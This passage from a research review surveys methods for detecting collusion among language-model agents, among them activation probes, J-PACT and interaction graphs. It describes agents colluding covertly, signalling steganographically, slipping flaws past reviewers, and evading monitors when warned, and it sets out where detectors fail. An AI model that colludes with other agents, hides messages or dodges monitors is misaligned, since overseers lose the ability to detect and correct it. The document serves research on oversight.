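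Rose and colleagues then applied the detectors, without retraining, to two other sets of scenarios. The first, Transfer, has six new kinds of task, such as slipping a security flaw past code reviewers or talking up a stock. In the second, Stego, one blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through innocent-looking conversation. The table gives the AUROC of the best of five methods.

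| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These figures are optimistic because an overseer would have to choose a method beforehand. With Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment scored 1.00 on Stego but 0.48 on Transfer, and Peak Suspicion perfectly separated colluding from innocent runs in code review. But Peak Suspicion scored only 0.32 when the colluders sabotaged a software release, which means it usually ranked the innocent runs as more suspicious.

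Detection was also harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the five methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on Transfer but still close to 1 on Stego.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of the collusion runs in Transfer. But Transfer has only 36 innocent runs, so meeting a 1% rate means flagging none of them. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reanalysed the released data and found that the best method for each model caught only 17% to 23%.

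Rose and colleagues also tested agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a bug limited the length of their messages, so neither could do this properly. Some accepted the work anyway, and the researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, though some of these may reflect bad judgment rather than collusion. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. A text monitor would also have had little evidence to use, since the agents wrote collusive reasoning in only two of the 229 rounds.

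### Concepts shared by a pair

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tried to detect collusion from what pairs of agents have in common. They used a technique that translates activations from the middle of a model's computation into words the model is likely to output. The J-space is the set of activation patterns that a few such words can describe.

In the first test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash played all four agents in Core. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space, compared with 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. In 35 of 50 collusion runs (70%), the colluding pair shared one of these concepts and neither honest agent had it. In the control runs, a pair shared one of these concepts that the other two agents lacked in only 4 of 50 (8%).

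The 70% figure is probably too high for new cases, because Molinari and Bettineschi built their word lists from words that these same colluders used unusually often. The colluders' prompts also told them to mislead the committee, so the words might reflect that instruction rather than a decision to follow it.

Their detector, J-PACT, needs no word list and no labelled examples. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the share of agent $i$'s J-space that concept $c$ takes up, and let $g_{ij,c}=\sqrt{z_{i,c}z_{j,c}}$. For each pair, J-PACT calculates how much more strongly the two agents share the concept with each other than with the rest of the group:

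$$r_{ij,c}=\max\left(0,\;g_{ij,c}-\frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k\ne i,j}(g_{ik,c}+g_{jk,c})\right),$$

where $N$ is now the number of agents. Suppose "mislead" takes up 4% of the J-space of both A and B. If it takes up 1% for each of the other two agents, the pair A and B scores 0.02. If it takes up 4% for everyone, they score 0, so a concept that the task brings up for all the agents cancels out. J-PACT averages these scores over concepts, layers and rounds, and reports the pair with the highest average.

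| Average AUROC over four models | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PACT, no labels | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| NARCBench probes, trained on labels | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

J-PACT assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. In Transfer they have different roles, and two honest reviewers share concepts that a developer doesn't. J-PACT also had only one round of observations per agent in Transfer, compared with three in Core. That probably explains only part of the drop, because J-PACT still scored 0.781 on Core with a single round. Most real teams divide up their work, so the Transfer result is more relevant to an overseer.

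When J-PACT flagged a Core run at a 5% false-alarm rate, it picked out either the colluding pair or the two honest agents in 99% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. It doesn't distinguish the colluding pair from the honest one. In a group of four, the agents outside one pair form the other pair, so the formula subtracts the same amount from both. The overseer would have to investigate all four agents, but would know which two pairs they form.

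### What the high scores measured

In the runs it keeps, NARCBench labels every agent instructed to collude as a colluder, and no honest agent has such instructions. A detector could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) tests this possibility and finds that recognising the instructions explains most of the probes' success.

The researchers used committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B. The number of agents instructed to collude ranged from one to all but one. The main test had 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 innocent discussions. In 300 of the innocent discussions, some agents received the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided to refuse. In another 600, agents used a private channel for honest coordination.

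The first pitfall is testing detectors after the vote. If the tester counts only successful collusion, every run labeled as collusion contains votes for the colluders' option. A rule that flags any group with such a vote then scores an AUROC of 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote. Language models that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and only 0.67 before it. The researchers therefore score every attempt before the vote, whether or not it later succeeds.

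The second pitfall is that a detector may respond to an agent's instructions rather than to collusion. A probe trained with the published NARCBench method scored 0.46 at separating colluders from agents that had refused to collude, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of ordinary agents.

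The researchers then trained a stronger probe, with refusers and other look-alikes among its innocent examples. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe's training included no text with these parts removed, which may explain some of the fall. With the instructions in place, the probe also flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for their option. On a code-review task and with two other models, the AUROC without the instructions was higher, between 0.75 and 0.80.

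The third pitfall affects comparisons with text-based monitors. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. To find the limit for a monitor that tracks public positions, the researchers labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on each agent's position in each round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of all attempts and none of those without public advocacy. The stronger probe caught 77% of the attempts without public advocacy, mainly because the colluders' instructions affect their activations but not the public record.

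Missing the invisible attempts may matter less than one would expect from the 57% figure, because by the paper's figures about 14% of them succeeded, compared with about 78% of the attempts in which a colluder argued openly. Text monitors also do better when agents collude more openly. On another team's recordings of agents that colluded openly without instructions, a simple word-count classifier scored 0.89 and the stronger probe scored 0.50.

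### Evidence of a decision

The researchers found two kinds of evidence that activations reflect more than the instructions. In the first experiment, they gave agents the colluders' instructions but added that joining was entirely their choice. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Both groups had the same instructions, so a probe trained to tell them apart can't rely on those instructions. When the researchers counted only the clearest cases as joiners, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 in scenarios it hadn't seen. In the main test, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, and 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions.

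This decision probe is still a weak detector. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding more examples of agents that joined in collusion didn't improve it. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the goal into the model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. They fine-tuned one version of the model on replies by colluders and another on replies by honest coordinators. In a pilot, agents using the first version voted for the target 96% of the time, and those using the second never did. The stronger probe separated the two groups of agents with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe with 0.928.

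Both probes still worked on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target, scoring 0.991 and 0.891. But the colluders had sometimes already discussed the target in private, and excluding everything after the first such discussion left only 133 of their messages. On these, the stronger probe scored 0.970, while the decision probe scored 0.668, with a confidence interval that includes chance level. The fine-tuning might also have left traces in the colluders' writing style that are unrelated to any goal.

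A high AUROC again didn't make a probe usable as an alarm. With the threshold from the main test, the stronger probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of runs with the honest version and 28% with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the trained-in goal.

An overseer who can read the prompts doesn't need a probe to find explicit instructions. A probe is more useful when someone has hijacked an agent or slipped instructions into its input out of the overseer's sight. But when the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the share of collusion attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss.

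### Which detectors name the colluders

Before the vote, the stronger probe combined with a scan statistic identified the colluding group almost perfectly, without being given its size. In this benchmark, that mostly means identifying the agents that received the instructions. The table compares this method with the other detectors. "Caught" is the share of collusion attempts detected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent groups flagged.

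| Detector | What it uses | Agents (colluders) | Caught | False-alarm rate | Names colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage | actions | 6 (2) | not reported | not reported | no, needs their names first |
| Best language-model judge | public messages | 3–8 (1 to all but 1) | 25% | 1% | poorly |
| Word-count classifier | public messages | 3–8 (1 to all but 1) | 20% | 1% | partly |
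| NARCBench probe, on Transfer | activations | 4 (2) | 38% | 1%, from 36 runs | scores each agent, but only tested on whole groups |
| J-PACT, on Core | activations | 4 (2) | not reported | 5% | as one of two pairs |
| Stronger probe | activations | 3–8 (1 to all but 1) | 86% | 1% | yes, mostly by their instructions |
| Decision probe | activations | 3–8 (1 to all but 1) | 45% | 1% | not reported |

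The rows with groups of three to eight agents come from the same test and are directly comparable. Each false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of innocent group used in that test. When the researchers moved the stronger probe from committees to code review without resetting its threshold, the rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. When they moved it from code review to committees, the rate rose to 4%.

The detectors in the table that use activations all need access to the internals of every agent's model. An overseer whose agents run on another company's closed model would have to rely on actions and messages, or ask that company to run the detector.

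### Prices that match without messages

Anthropic's pricing experiment, published in August 2026, is a difficult case for all of these methods because its agents could collude through a public listings board alone.

A graph of messages between eight such sellers would have no links. If the overseer counts the board as a channel, the graph would have all 56 possible directed links, but so would a graph of eight honest competitors who check each other's prices. An influence graph would distinguish colluders from competitors only if the two groups reacted differently to prices, and its links would fade once prices stopped moving.

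Several of the detectors also depend on having innocent agents in the group. The coalition advantage compares colluders with other sellers, so it doesn't work if every seller colludes. J-PACT would subtract any concept that all the sellers share equally. The scan statistic in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* similarly compares suspects with the rest of the group, so it can't flag the whole group. An overseer could instead compare the prices with what competition would produce. This is similar to how *Colosseum* compares an outcome with a known standard, but there is rarely a formula for the competitive price in a real market.

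### What a graph could add

None of the four studies compares its detectors with one that uses an interaction graph. Rose and colleagues include a graph in their definition of collusion, which requires that all members of a colluding group have communicated, directly or through others. But their detectors don't use the graph, and they mention SentinelAgent, a graph-based monitor, without testing it on NARCBench. CASPIAN uses a graph, but its published tests cover attacks that spread between agents, not collusion, so its scores aren't comparable.

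These benchmarks would also be a poor test of a graph. In Core, every agent sees the whole public discussion, so a contact graph built from it looks the same whether or not anyone colludes. If the overseer could also see who used the private channel, the graph would reveal every collusion run without a probe, because the control runs have no private round. Like the votes, this would leak the answer. The November benchmark is better because refusers and honest coordinators also use private channels. Flagging every group with private contact there would produce false positives for up to 900 of the 1,900 innocent groups, or 47%.

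J-PACT's pair scores form a kind of graph, but its links don't represent contact or influence. If an outsider gave two agents the same secret instructions, they could share concepts without interacting. Similarly, when probes score agents one at a time, two agents that each deceive the committee alone could look like partners. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* includes 300 runs with agents told to deceive alone, but reports them separately and doesn't count them as innocent. A record of contact between the suspects would help distinguish these cases.

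Indirect evidence suggests that knowing which agents belong together helps with detection. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. An accurate interaction graph could provide that information.

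In a large population, a graph might help an overseer tell colluders from innocent agents that a probe has wrongly flagged, as a rough calculation illustrates. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 agents collude, and 60% of pairs within the group and 2% of other pairs have a link. If a probe catches half the colluders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent agents, the overseer has about 15 suspects, of whom five are guilty. The ten pairs among those five have about six links, while the other 95 pairs of suspects have about two in total.

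The advantage shrinks if records are missing. If the log has 30% of the links, about 1.8 remain among the colluders and 0.6 among the other pairs. If the colluders keep 95% of their links out of an otherwise complete log, they have about 0.3 visible links and the graph no longer helps. The calculation also assumes that the probe's false alarms are scattered. An honest team with an unusual shared prompt could set off the probe for all its members, who would also have many links.

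To test whether this works in practice, researchers would have to compare a probe, a graph and the two combined on the same groups, at the same false-alarm rate, and include honest teams that communicate as much as the colluders do. The groups would need to be much larger than eight agents, because an overseer can investigate every member of a small group without a graph. Researchers would also have to test J-PACT on agents that receive the instructions and refuse, because Molinari and Bettineschi used only NARCBench, which has no such agents.
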